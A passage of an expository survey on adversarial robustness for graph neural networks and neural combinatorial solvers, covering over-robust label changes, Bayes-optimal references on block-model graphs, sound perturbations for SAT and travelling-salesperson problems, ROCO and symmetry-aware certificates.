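If the model is already wrong on the clean graph, its mistake counts as an ordinary error. The graph is over-robust when the opposite happens under attack:

1. $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$: the model is right on the clean graph.
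2. $g(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$: the change alters the true label.
3. $f(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$: the model keeps its old prediction.

With two classes, these definitions cover every way in which a model that starts out right can become wrong:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | Right | Adversarial |
| True label changes | Over-robust | Right |

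With more than two classes, the model can be wrong on the new graph without either definition applying. This happens if the true label changes from A to B and the prediction changes from A to C. The same would often happen with counts, for example if the true count rose from 12 to 15 and the prediction only from 12 to 13.

A definition of adversarial graphs isn't enough on its own, as a constant classifier shows. Like the constant regression model earlier, it never changes its prediction, so it has no adversarial graphs under any budget. But wherever its prediction is right and an allowed change alters the true label, the changed graph is over-robust. A more realistic case is a network that uses only a node's own features, since no edge attack can change its predictions either.

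Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had already found this problem in image models with strong guarantees. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, they altered pictures of handwritten digits until people read them differently, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. One model they tested was certified to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. On images altered within that limit, the model agreed with people only 60% of the time when a program made the changes and 12% when a person did. The certificate still held because it covered only the original labels, and many of the true labels had changed.

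### How a node's most likely class flips

To apply their definitions, Gosch and colleagues needed graphs for which they knew the rule behind the labels. They generated them with a contextual stochastic block model, which adds nodes one at a time:

1. Toss a fair coin to put the new node in class A or class B.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution centred on a point that depends on its class.
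3. Link it to each existing node with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't.

They set $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$ in graphs of 1,000 nodes to roughly match the numbers of same-class and different-class links that a paper has in Cora.

The recipe is known, and it determines the probability of each class given the features, the links and the other nodes' labels. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most likely class. It is a natural reference because no classifier with the same information can make fewer errors on average.

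Suppose the existing nodes are split equally between the classes, and the new node has $a$ links to class A and $b$ links to class B. The log-odds in favour of A are then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = s + (a-b)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} \approx s + 1.44\,(a-b),$$

where $s$ is the evidence from the node's features. Each extra link to class B divides the odds of A by about 4.2. Take a node with three links to class A, none to class B, and features that slightly favour A, with $s = 0.5$:

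| Links added to class B | Log-odds of A | Probability of A | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.82 | 99% | A |
| 1 | 3.38 | 97% | A |
| 2 | 1.94 | 87% | A |
| 3 | 0.50 | 62% | A |
| 4 | −0.94 | 28% | B |

The graph is an adversarial example if a model switches to B after two added links, and an over-robust example if the model still predicts A after four. Deleting a link to class A has the same effect as adding one to class B, and Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the most efficient ways to change the Bayes classifier's prediction. A budget equal to this node's degree, three edits, therefore cannot change its most likely class. The looser rule of the degree plus two allows five edits, which is enough to change it.

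Testing whether the graph still looks natural doesn't prevent such label flips. A degree-preserving swap that replaces one A–A edge and one B–B edge with two A–B edges shifts the log-odds of all four nodes by 2.88 against their own class. Similarity tests are also unreliable because the two classes' features overlap. In a large graph, an attacker can usually find class-B nodes that look like class A and link the target to them.

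Calling the most likely class the "true label" can be misleading. In this model, the coin toss settles a node's class before the node has any links, so editing the links later doesn't change its class. It can change only which class is most likely given the graph, assuming every link is genuine. Dai and colleagues introduce their attack with the example of a criminal who befriends people with good credit to fool a credit model. The new friendships don't make the criminal any more trustworthy. But if they would also change the Bayes classifier's answer, the attack isn't adversarial under Gosch and colleagues' definition, and a model that still flags the criminal counts as over-robust.

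The definition makes more sense when the node has changed. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an ordinary social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's new links are real evidence about the person now using it, so a model that keeps the old label is wrong. As with the seller's floor area, the right standard depends on whether the attacker changes the facts or only the record of them.

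### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

With the true label in the definition, Gosch and colleagues prove that a classifier for a newly added node does not have to give up accuracy to be robust. Let $L(f)$ be the probability that $f$ misclassifies the new node. Let $L_{\text{adv}}(f)$ be the probability that an attacker can find an adversarial graph for it, and $L_{\text{over}}(f)$ the probability that they can find an over-robust one. In $L_{\text{adv}}$, it makes no difference whether the prediction is compared with the old or the new true label, because only changes that keep the label count. Training then minimises

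$$L(f) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}(f) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{over}}(f),$$

with any non-negative weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The theorem assumes that the set of classifiers under consideration includes a Bayes-optimal one, that the reference classifier is itself Bayes-optimal, and that exact ties between classes have probability zero. Under these assumptions, every classifier that minimises the total is Bayes-optimal.

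The proof has three steps:

1. A Bayes-optimal classifier has the smallest possible $L$. Since there are no ties, a classifier that disagrees with it on more than a negligible share of graphs has a strictly larger $L$.
2. The reference is also Bayes-optimal, so the two give the same answers and change them together. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore has no adversarial or over-robust graphs, and both robustness terms are zero.
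3. The robustness terms can't be negative. Any other classifier has a larger $L$ and gains nothing elsewhere, so its total is larger.

Suggala and colleagues had proved a similar result for independent data points. They also showed that if the old label stays fixed while the input changes, accuracy and robustness are guaranteed to be compatible only if almost no input lies within the attacker's reach of one with a different true label. Otherwise, a large enough weight on robustness makes the classifier less accurate. In the block-model example, a budget of five edits breaks this condition. The conflict arises because the label stays fixed, as the target does in Bahmani's theorem for regression.

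The two robustness terms cannot replace accuracy. Gosch and colleagues point out that both terms are zero for a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer, although it is the worst possible classifier. This happens because both definitions require the classifier to be right on the clean graph, which it never is.

The agreement in step 2 must also extend to the attacked graphs. In a block model it does, because any pattern of links has some chance of arising naturally. But if attacked inputs never occur in ordinary data, a classifier can reach the best possible accuracy whatever it answers on them. Suggala and colleagues construct such a case, in which training for accuracy alone almost always leads to a classifier that is perfect on clean data but can be fooled on at least 95% of inputs, even though a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists.

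The assumption that the available classifiers include a Bayes-optimal one is also doubtful for ordinary GNNs. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, while the GNNs that Gosch and colleagues tested receive only features and edges when making a prediction. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) finds that a simple GCN on block-model graphs needs many rounds of message passing to approach the best possible accuracy. Even then, the GCN doesn't use the features well enough when they carry most of the information.

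A classifier that is slightly less accurate than the best one can be much less robust. In another of Suggala and colleagues' examples, the most accurate linear classifier that uses only half the features comes within 10 percentage points of the best error rate, but an attacker can fool it on more than 95% of inputs with very small changes to each feature.

### What to do without a reference

The main objection to these definitions is that real graphs come without a reference classifier. Nobody knows the process that generated Cora, for example. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) note in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that the lack of a reference classifier limits experiments to simple synthetic data or studies with human participants, who are little help with large graphs.

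Tramèr and colleagues prove a sharper version of the objection. If a distance measure always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels, one could classify any new input perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task. Similarly, if the equivalence indicator worked for every pair of graphs, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify all the other graphs, and there would be little need to train a model.

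One reply is that a reference used only for testing can take more time or computation than the model, or use information the model doesn't have. With the block model, for example, the experimenter knows how the graph was generated and the GNN doesn't. It is less certain that the findings carry over to real networks. Block models don't reproduce the power-law degrees of many real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues also used a second kind of synthetic graph that does. Both kinds assume a simple relation between links and labels, which may not hold for real papers' citations and subjects. For real networks, the researchers used a node's degree as a rough guide to how many edits might change its label.

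Another reply is to use changes whose effect on the label is known even though the labelling rule isn't. Renumbering a graph's nodes can alter much of its adjacency matrix, but the graph stays the same and each node keeps its label. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore use graph edit distance, which doesn't depend on the numbering. GNNs normally ignore numbering, so a guarantee against, say, three edge changes also covers every renumbered version of those graphs. But the definition still assumes that the three edge changes themselves keep the label because they are small.

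### Taking meaning from a hidden layer

A third reply is to learn what a graph means from data. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, try to do this in an attack designed to preserve the "primary semantics" of each node, meaning the part that matters for its class. They train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and take the vector it computes for each node after the first layer. They assume that this vector has the form

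$$h = d\,P + e\,T,$$

where $P$ is the same for every node in a class and $T$ contains the node's less relevant details. The numbers $d$ and $e$ set the strength of each part.

A weighted average of several such vectors from one class is still a multiple of $P$ plus a mixture of the details. The attack uses this in two stages:

1. It replaces node vectors with averages over the same class and adjusts the weights to cause as many errors as possible in the GCN's second layer. A penalty keeps the new vectors close to the originals, partly to stop the share of $P$ from becoming too small.
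2. It searches for edge changes within the budget that make the first layer produce vectors close to the new ones.

With 10% of Cora's edges changed, AHSG cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.3% to 64.6%, compared with 67.3% for the next best method, GraD. To check whether labels had stayed the same, Yuan and colleagues used the Bayes-optimal classifier on block-model graphs. It classified 92.4% of nodes correctly before any attack and still classified 90.3% correctly after AHSG, while the GCN's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 58.6%. GraD cut the GCN's accuracy to a similar 59.3%, but the Bayes-optimal classifier was right both before and after that attack on only 78.3% of nodes. Changes in nodes' most likely class could therefore explain much of GraD's apparent success, but not most of AHSG's.

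This is good evidence that AHSG finds better attacks, but it doesn't make the hidden layer a reliable guide to the true label. The formula for $h$ is an assumption that would fit any set of vectors, because one could choose any $P$ for a class and call the remainder $T$. The algebra doesn't show that $P$ is what makes a paper belong to its subject.

Using a learned reference to define the true label is circular when the reference resembles the model under test. If they are the same network, the model would get a perfect score regardless of its predictions. No graph could be adversarial or over-robust, because the same network's prediction would have to both change and stay the same.

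Two different networks can make the same mistakes too. An ordinary message-passing network gives the same output for a six-node ring and two separate triangles. If it were the reference for counting triangles and correctly gave 0 for the ring, it would also give 0 for the two triangles. A better model that correctly changed its answer from 0 to 2 when the ring was rewired into the triangles would then count as fooled.

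An imperfect reference also undermines the no-trade-off theorem. Suggala and colleagues point out that if the reference isn't Bayes-optimal, the accuracy term pulls the model towards the best classifier while the robustness term pulls it towards the reference. The more weight robustness gets, the more of the reference's mistakes the model learns. Where no exact reference is available, they suggest using a "teacher" network trained on a large amount of related data. This would be less circular if the teacher had information that the tested model lacked, but the teacher would still need checking on graphs with known answers. Yuan and colleagues checked AHSG this way only on synthetic graphs, so we don't know how many true labels the attack changed on Cora.

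## Letting the true answer change when it can be worked out

An attack can be fair even if it changes the true answer, as long as a proof or a quick calculation gives the new one. The attacker then scores the model against the new answer, so the model is not penalized for correctly changing its prediction. This approach suits problems with exact rules, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, and it needs no reference classifier.

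### Scoring against the updated solution

In a combinatorial optimisation problem, one looks for the best option among a finite but usually enormous number. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked neural networks that attempt such problems. Let $x$ be the clean problem, $Y$ a known solution to it, and $\mathcal{P}(x, Y)$ the perturbation set. The attacker looks for

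$$\max_{\tilde x \in \mathcal{P}(x,Y)} \ell\big(f(\tilde x), \tilde Y\big), \qquad \tilde Y = h(\tilde x, x, Y),$$

where $h$ is a rule that turns the old solution into a solution of the changed problem. Geisler and colleagues call the perturbations *sound* if the resulting solution is provably correct for every problem in the set. The perturbations are also *efficient* if $h$ works without solving the changed problem from scratch. Running an exact solver on every candidate would make any perturbation set sound, but an attack may try hundreds of candidates, and the solver could take exponentially long on each.

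Sometimes only the updated solution makes sense as a target. If an attacker adds a city to a tour problem, the old tour misses that city and is no longer a valid answer. The loss must also treat equally good answers alike, since a problem can have several shortest tours. Comparing costs achieves this. With $c$ for the length of a tour and $\hat Y$ for the model's tour, the optimality gap is

$$\frac{c(\hat Y) - c(\tilde Y)}{c(\tilde Y)}.$$

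If the shortest tour is 4 km and the model's is 4.2 km, the gap is 5%, whichever shortest tour $h$ returns.

Geisler and colleagues argue that the budget means something different here. For images, it protects the label, because a large enough change to a picture of a panda leaves a picture of something else, or of nothing. A set of cities has a shortest tour however far an attacker moves them, so with sound perturbations the budget instead measures distribution shift, or how far the test problems may drift from the training problems. The labels do stay correct at any budget, but a small budget is still informative because a failure after a few edits is more surprising than one on a problem unlike anything in the training data.

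Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, also reject unnoticeable changes as a goal for delivery routes, because moving one customer can change the whole best route. They add that a solver could fail without an attacker, on an unlucky set of new customers, so a logistics company could use these attacks to check the solver before relying on it.

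### Editing a logical formula

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Geisler and colleagues give the example

$$(v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \neg v_3) \land (v_1 \lor v_3),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The brackets enclose *clauses*, and each entry in a clause, such as $v_2$ or $\neg v_3$, is a *literal*. Setting $v_1$ true, $v_2$ false and $v_3$ true satisfies the formula. To a GNN, the formula is a graph with a node for each clause and each possible literal, and an edge wherever a clause contains a literal. Adding or deleting a literal is therefore an edge change.

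A satisfiable formula stays satisfiable as long as every clause keeps at least one literal from a known solution. In the example, the solution's literals are $v_1$, $\neg v_2$ and $v_3$. An attacker could change the formula to

$$(\neg v_2 \lor \neg v_3) \land (v_3).$$

This makes four edits to a formula that had only five literals, but the same solution still works because $\neg v_2$ makes the first clause true and $v_3$ makes the second true. Neural solvers can be sensitive to much smaller edits. With at most 5% of the literals changed under this rule, NeuroSAT, a message-passing solver, recognised fewer than 20% of satisfiable formulas.

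For an unsatisfiable formula, there are two rules:

- **Deleting literals** is safe if every clause keeps at least one. Each deletion removes a way to make a clause true, so the formula remains impossible to satisfy.
- **Adding, deleting or changing clauses** is safe if the formula still contains a group of clauses that cannot all be true together. The formula needs every clause to be true, so such a group rules out any solution.

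The condition on deletions is needed because Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as absent. The formula $(v_1) \land (\neg v_1)$ is unsatisfiable, but emptying its second clause leaves $(v_1)$, which is satisfiable.

All these rules preserve the yes-or-no answer, although they may change the solution. Appending $(v_1) \land (\neg v_1)$ to a satisfiable formula would just as certainly change the answer from yes to no. Geisler and colleagues mention such changes but keep the answer fixed in their SAT experiments. Whether an edit preserves the answer also depends on the question. The original example has five solutions among its eight possible assignments and the edited version has two, so the correct output changes for a model that counts solutions but not for one that only decides satisfiability.

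Sound perturbations leave out some fair changes. The rule forbids changing the example to $(v_2) \land (v_3)$ because the known solution makes $v_2$ false, even though setting both variables to true satisfies the new formula. Any failure found under these rules is real, but a solver that resists every allowed attack may still fail on similar formulas.

### Adding a city to a shortest tour

The travelling salesperson problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Suppose the best tour is known and an attacker adds a city $Z$. Placing $Z$ between cities $A$ and $B$ costs

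$$I(A,B) = d(A,Z) + d(B,Z) - d(A,B),$$

where $d$ is distance. Geisler and colleagues prove that if $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the old tour and $I(P,Q)$ is smaller than the insertion cost for every other pair of cities, the new best tour is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$.

The shortest tour of four cities at the corners of a unit square has length 4. Suppose we add a fifth city at (0.5, −0.1), just below the bottom edge.

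| Neighbours of the new city | Insertion cost |
|---|---|
| Ends of the bottom edge | 0.02 |
| Ends of either diagonal | 0.30 |
| Ends of the left or right edge | 0.72 |
| Ends of the top edge | 1.42 |

Inserting the new city along the bottom edge adds the least length, so the new best tour has length 4.02. The table includes the diagonals, which are not part of the old tour, because adding a city could change the best order of the others.

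The proof compares two tours:

1. Let $R$ and $S$ be the neighbours of $Z$ on the new best tour. Removing $Z$ and joining $R$ to $S$ gives a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old best tour. The new best tour is therefore at least $I(R,S)$ longer than the old one.
2. Inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives a valid new tour that is exactly $I(P,Q)$ longer than the old one. The new best tour cannot be longer than this.
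3. Together, these give $I(R,S) \le I(P,Q)$. Since $I(P,Q)$ is strictly the smallest insertion cost, $R$ and $S$ must be $P$ and $Q$.

In the square, any tour that gives the new city other neighbours has a length of at least 4.30.

The attack moves the new cities in whichever direction raises the model's loss. If a city breaks the insertion condition, the attack makes up to three corrective moves and discards the city if it still fails. The rule also works for several additions, as long as each new city meets the condition given those already added. Geisler and colleagues added five cities to each problem. They still needed a solution to the clean problem, which they got from a conventional solver. That solution was only near-optimal, so its small error would carry over to the updated tour.

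They also give a shortcut for ordinary distances. When the new city lies inside the convex hull of the old cities (the shape a rubber band would make around them), the method can skip pairs of hull cities that are not next to each other on the hull. Placing the new city between such a pair would force the tour to cross itself, and a shortest tour never does.

The shortcut can fail when the new city lies outside the hull. For example, with cities at (0, 0), (5, −0.5), (10, 0) and (5, 0.5) and a new one at (4, −6), the shortcut accepts an insertion between (0, 0) and (5, −0.5), which gives a tour of length 27.9. But a tour that puts the new city between (0, 0) and (10, 0) and visits the two middle cities on the way back has length 26.7. Such cases may be rare with 20 to 40 randomly scattered cities, and Geisler and colleagues report checking their rules empirically. The full condition, which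 checks every pair, avoids this problem.

A more basic limitation is that each type of problem needs its own theorem. Zhou and colleagues point out that the insertion rule is hard to extend to delivery vehicles with limited capacity. If the four original stops already fill the van, it can't serve a fifth on the same trip, however close that stop is to the route. The best plan might then need a second trip and a different split of customers between the trips.

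They also note that a change in the best answer rules out some standard defences. TRADES, for example, trains a classifier to give similar outputs on clean and attacked inputs. That is sensible when both inputs have the same label, but here it would train the model to repeat an outdated route.

### Accuracy and robustness when answers are exact

Geisler and colleagues prove that a sufficiently expressive solver doesn't have to trade accuracy for robustness under sound perturbations. Changed problems still have correct answers, so a perfect solver has zero loss on both clean and changed problems, and the smallest possible adversarial loss is zero. If the perturbation set includes the clean problem, any solver that reaches this minimum also solves the clean problems. Unlike Gosch and colleagues' theorem for node classification, this proof doesn't need a Bayes-optimal reference, because the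 answers contain no randomness.

The result doesn't show that a realistic network can reach the minimum. SAT and the travelling salesperson problem are NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly. A limited network may have to give up some accuracy on clean problems to do better on attacked ones. Zhou and colleagues observed this when they used attacked problems to train POMO, a network that builds delivery routes. They attribute it mainly to the network's limited capacity. Using several networks reduced this trade-off. With roughly equal training time, their collaborating networks had an optimality gap of 0.118% on clean problems and 0.236% on attacked ones, compared with 0.246% and 0.278% for standard adversarial training.

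### ROCO's weaker guarantee

For large problems, even the clean solution may be too expensive to find. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, therefore require only that a change cannot make the best possible cost worse. Their framework is called ROCO, short for Robust Combinatorial Optimization. Write $c^*(Q)$ for the best possible cost of a problem $Q$ and $c_f(Q)$ for the cost of the solver's answer. Changing $Q$ to $\tilde Q$ is a successful attack when

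$$c^*(\tilde Q) \le c^*(Q) \quad\text{and}\quad c_f(\tilde Q) > c_f(Q).$$

The solver's cost has gone up while the best possible cost has not, so the gap between them must have grown. This can be concluded without knowing the best cost before or after the change. The attacker can ensure that the best cost does not rise by loosening a constraint or lowering some of the costs in the problem.

| Task | Goal | Allowed change |
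|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Finish all jobs as early as possible | Remove a requirement that one job wait for another |
| Asymmetric tour, where distance can depend on direction | Find the shortest tour | Halve one distance |
| Maximum coverage | Choose a limited number of sets that cover the most valuable elements | Add an element to a set |
| Coverage with a constraint | Cover the most valuable black elements while covering few white ones | Add a black element to a set |

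In all four tasks, the solver's old answer stays valid and is at least as good as before. A successful attack therefore makes the solver return a worse answer than the one it had already found.

A small coverage problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the goal is to cover as many elements as possible with two of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3}. A greedy solver always picks the set that adds the most new elements, so it picks the first two and covers all six. Adding 4 and 5 to the third set makes it {2, 3, 4, 5}, the largest of the three, so the solver now picks it first. Either remaining set then adds only one element, for a total of five, although the original choice would still have covered six.

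Lu and colleagues searched for damaging changes with four methods, including random search and a reinforcement-learning agent. The attacker only needs to see the solver's output, so the framework also works on conventional software that has no gradients. The agent could change up to 20 edges in the scheduling and tour problems and 10 in the coverage problems. The table shows how much worse each solver's average result became on the smallest problems; negative numbers mean the result improved.

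| Task and solver | Random changes | Reinforcement-learning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, Tetris heuristic | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Tour, nearest neighbour | −1.1% | 12.9% |
| Tour, LKH3 | −2.7% | 0.1% |
| Coverage, CBC with 0.5 seconds | 2.3% | 30.0% |
| Coverage, Gurobi with 0.5 seconds | −0.1% | 1.1% |
| Constrained coverage, Gurobi with 1 second | −1.8% | 24.4% |

Random changes often helped, as expected, since they could only make the problem easier or leave its best cost the same. The targeted attacks did far more harm, so a general sensitivity to edits does not fully explain the damage.

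The abstract of the published version, *ROCO* (Lu et al., 2023), reports a drop of over 20% for Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. This figure applies only to the smallest constrained-coverage problems, with a one-second time limit. On the two larger sizes, with two- and five-second limits, the drops were 12.5% and 11.8%. Gurobi can find the exact optimum given enough time, and Lu and colleagues found that without a time limit it took much longer on the attacked problems. The attack on Gurobi therefore mainly exposes slow search, which is a weakness for a user with a deadline but differs from a neural network settling on a wrong answer.

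ROCO's criterion can also miss failures. Suppose the best cost falls from 100 to 80 while the solver's cost falls only from 105 to 104. The gap has grown from 5 to 24, but the attack doesn't count as a success because the solver's cost went down. This probably matters for LKH3, a strong tour solver. Randomly halving distances shortened its tours by 2.7%, so the best tours must often have become shorter too. The gap may have grown by more than the 0.1% cost increase measured under attack. Zhou and colleagues add that requiring the optimum to be no worse may narrow the search for hard problems.

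*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classifies both the city-insertion rule and ROCO as ways to generate hard instances, which is fair because neither depends on a malicious attacker.

### Testing both kinds of change on spanning trees

Letting the true answer change can also reveal a model whose predictions stay the same when they should change. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) does this for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all of a graph's nodes with the lowest total weight, and the model predicts whether each edge belongs to it. If all weights differ, an edge is left out exactly when it is the heaviest edge on some cycle.

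They used three changes with provable effects on the original edges:

- **Attaching a new graph by one edge** changes no original label, because the connecting edge creates no cycle.
- **Attaching a new graph by two edges** creates a cycle through old and new parts. If any original label changes, exactly one edge leaves the tree. Dong and Qin used an exact algorithm to keep only the cases where this happens.
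- **Lowering the weight of an unused edge** far enough brings it into the tree and pushes exactly one other edge out.

For example, suppose the original graph has two nodes, A and B, joined by an edge of weight 5, and the new graph has two nodes, C and D, joined by an edge of weight 1. Linking A to C leaves the edge A–B in the tree, since nothing else connects B to the rest. If an attacker also links B to D, the four edges form a cycle. If both links have weights below 1, A–B is the heaviest edge in the cycle and drops out of the tree.

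Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to give the same predictions before and after one-edge attachments. On graphs with 16 nodes and attachments of the same size, this cut the share of cases with a wrongly changed prediction from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. Accuracy on unchanged graphs barely changed. But the model also responded less often to two-edge attachments that did change the true answer, with the rate falling from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

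Training had made the model more over-robust, in the sense used by Gosch and colleagues. It had apparently learned to ignore attached material, which only an attachment that changed the answer could reveal. A test with only label-preserving changes would have shown a clear improvement. So would a test that also included the weight change, because the model still responded to that change about 99.5% of the time.

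The two kinds of attachment are not perfectly matched, because the two-edge links had lower weights and the selection kept only cases where a label changed. But these differences cannot explain the drop, since the models were tested on the same two-edge cases before and after the special training.

This trade-off is avoidable on this task. Dong and Qin ran the model without the special training separately on each part of the graph that stays connected when any single node is removed. It made no wrong changes and responded to 98.1% of the two-edge attachments. This method relies on knowing that cycles never extend across two such parts, so it doesn't work for every task.

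### Renumbering nodes and undoing the symmetry

Schuchardt and colleagues' definition of robustness for renumbered graphs also covers symmetries that change the answer in a known way. For example, if a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it.

A chain of four nodes has edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Renumbering the nodes along the chain as 2, 4, 1 and 3 changes the edges to 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The two lists have no edge in common, so twelve entries of the adjacency matrix change. A budget measured by comparing matrices would count six edge edits, even though the graph is still the same chain.

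The remedy is to measure distance after the best alignment. If $d$ is the ordinary distance between two inputs, the new one is

$$\hat d(x, x') = \min_{g} d(x, g \cdot x'),$$

where $g$ ranges over all the symmetry operations, here all the renumberings. Schuchardt and colleagues derive this formula from three requirements. The distance must not depend on which symmetric version of $x'$ one uses, it must never exceed the original distance, and it must otherwise stay as large as possible. Only this formula meets all three. When $d$ counts differing edges, $\hat d$ is the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of edge additions and deletions that turns one graph into a renumbered copy of the other. The two chains have an edit distance of zero.

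Renumbering the nodes can also change the correct outputs. Suppose a model predicts each node's number of neighbours. For the original chain, the correct outputs for nodes 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 2, 1. After the renumbering, they are 2, 1, 1, 2. Comparing the two lists directly would make a perfect model look fragile, because every output has changed even though all of them are correct.

Looking for the best match between the output lists would be too lenient. A model that returned 1, 1, 2, 2 for the renumbered chain would pass, because some reordering turns that list into the original one. Schuchardt and colleagues instead undo the specific renumbering that the attacker applied. A prediction is robust if

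$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\; g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\big) \le \delta$$

for every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and every $g$. Here $d_{\text{out}}$ measures the difference between outputs and $g^{-1}$ reverses $g$. For a graph-level output, such as a triangle count, renumbering should change nothing, so there is nothing to undo.

### What existing certificates cover

Checking this definition looks impractical at first, because even deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a given value is NP-hard. But a model that has the same symmetry as the task avoids the problem. For such a model, $f(g \cdot x') = g \cdot f(x')$, so undoing the renumbering gives

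$$g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x') = g^{-1}\cdot g\cdot f(x') = f(x').$$

The renumbering cancels out, leaving only the ordinary robustness condition. Existing certificates for standard GNNs therefore hold for graph edit distance with no extra computation.

The argument fails for models without the symmetry, such as language models that read a graph as text. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tests language models on ten random renumberings of the same graph. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), changing only the order of the nodes shifted a language model's accuracy by up to 56.7 percentage points, while a graph-aware alternative gave the same prediction in 11,997 of 12,000 cases. For the ordinary language model, a guarantee for one way of writing the graph wouldn't cover the others.

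Randomized smoothing can also break a symmetry that the original model has. For example, if the noise changed low-numbered nodes more than others, the smoothed prediction would depend on how the nodes were numbered. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that several common kinds of noise and averaging, including the random edge additions and deletions used for graphs, preserve the relevant symmetries.

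They applied this to a regression task, predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms. For changes of up to 2 femtometres, measured after the best rotation, shift and renumbering, the average bound on how much the predicted forces could change was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's test error. A typical chemical bond is more than 100,000 femtometres long, so the guarantee is relevant to rounding and measurement errors, as the researchers intended, but much less relevant to deliberate attacks. A more accurate model could also have weaker guarantees, as SphereNet had lower test errors than SchNet but bounds more than ten times as large.

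Schuchardt and colleagues also extended graph certificates to edits with different costs. If adding an edge costs 4 and deleting one costs 1, a budget of 4 allows one addition or four deletions. Raising a cost can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations, so certified accuracy should never fall. The size of the increase shows which kind of edit limits the guarantee. For a GCN on Cora-ML, raising the cost of additions increased certified accuracy substantially, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. Deletions mattered more on PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs with graph-level labels. At the same budget, certified accuracy was 61.2% when deletions cost 4 and additions 1, and 55.6% with the costs reversed.

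## Do small edge budgets preserve the true label?

Edge budgets assume that a few edits don't change the true label. Checking this requires a graph with a known labelling rule, so Gosch and colleagues used their block model and determined true labels with the Bayes-optimal classifier. A node's "true label" in their results is its most likely class given the graph.

### How often a few edges change the label

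For each setting, they generated ten 1,000-node training graphs. The average node has 3.93 links, 3.18 of them to nodes in its own class, compared with 3.90 and 3.16 in Cora. They then drew 1,000 test nodes for each graph and attached them one at a time.

Every node has 21 features, and $K$ controls how well they predict its class. $K$ is the distance between the centres of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. At $K = 0.1$ the classes overlap almost completely, and at $K = 5$ they hardly overlap.

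The researchers tried to change a test node's label by linking it to the nodes of the other class whose features were most similar to its own. The table shows how often this worked and how accurate the Bayes classifier was before any links were added.

| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and links | Label changed by 1 edge | By 3 edges | By as many edges as the degree | By the degree plus two |
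|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At $K = 1$, a single edge changes the true label of about one node in eleven, and three edges change nearly half. A budget of the node's degree plus two edges, which Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack, is enough to change almost every label.

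The log-odds formula explains the jump between the last two columns. If all of a node's links go to its own class, adding the same number of links to the other class cancels their effect, so only the features determine which class is more likely. Two more links shift the log-odds by another 2.88 against the original class, and at $K = 1$ the features outweigh that shift for only about 1% of nodes.

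The rates fall as $K$ grows because the features provide evidence that edge changes can't remove. On average, a node's features add $K^2/2$ to the log-odds of its own class, and its links add about 3.5. Each new link to the other class subtracts 1.44, so the average node reaches a tie after 2.8 new links at $K = 1$, 5.6 at $K = 3$ and 11.1 at $K = 5$.

Gosch and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on how common label-changing graphs are. They built only one altered graph per node for each budget, and a node may have many others within the same budget that change its label. But the share of affected nodes is probably not much higher than the table shows, because they prove that no other set of edits of the same size pushes the Bayes classifier further from a correct answer.

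These figures are shares of nodes, not of allowed graphs. Most graphs within a budget may well keep the label, because a randomly chosen new edge leads to the node's own class about half the time. But attackers don't choose edges at random. When Nettack chose the edits at $K = 1$, three edits still changed 43.6% of labels, and a budget of the node's degree plus two changed 90.1%.

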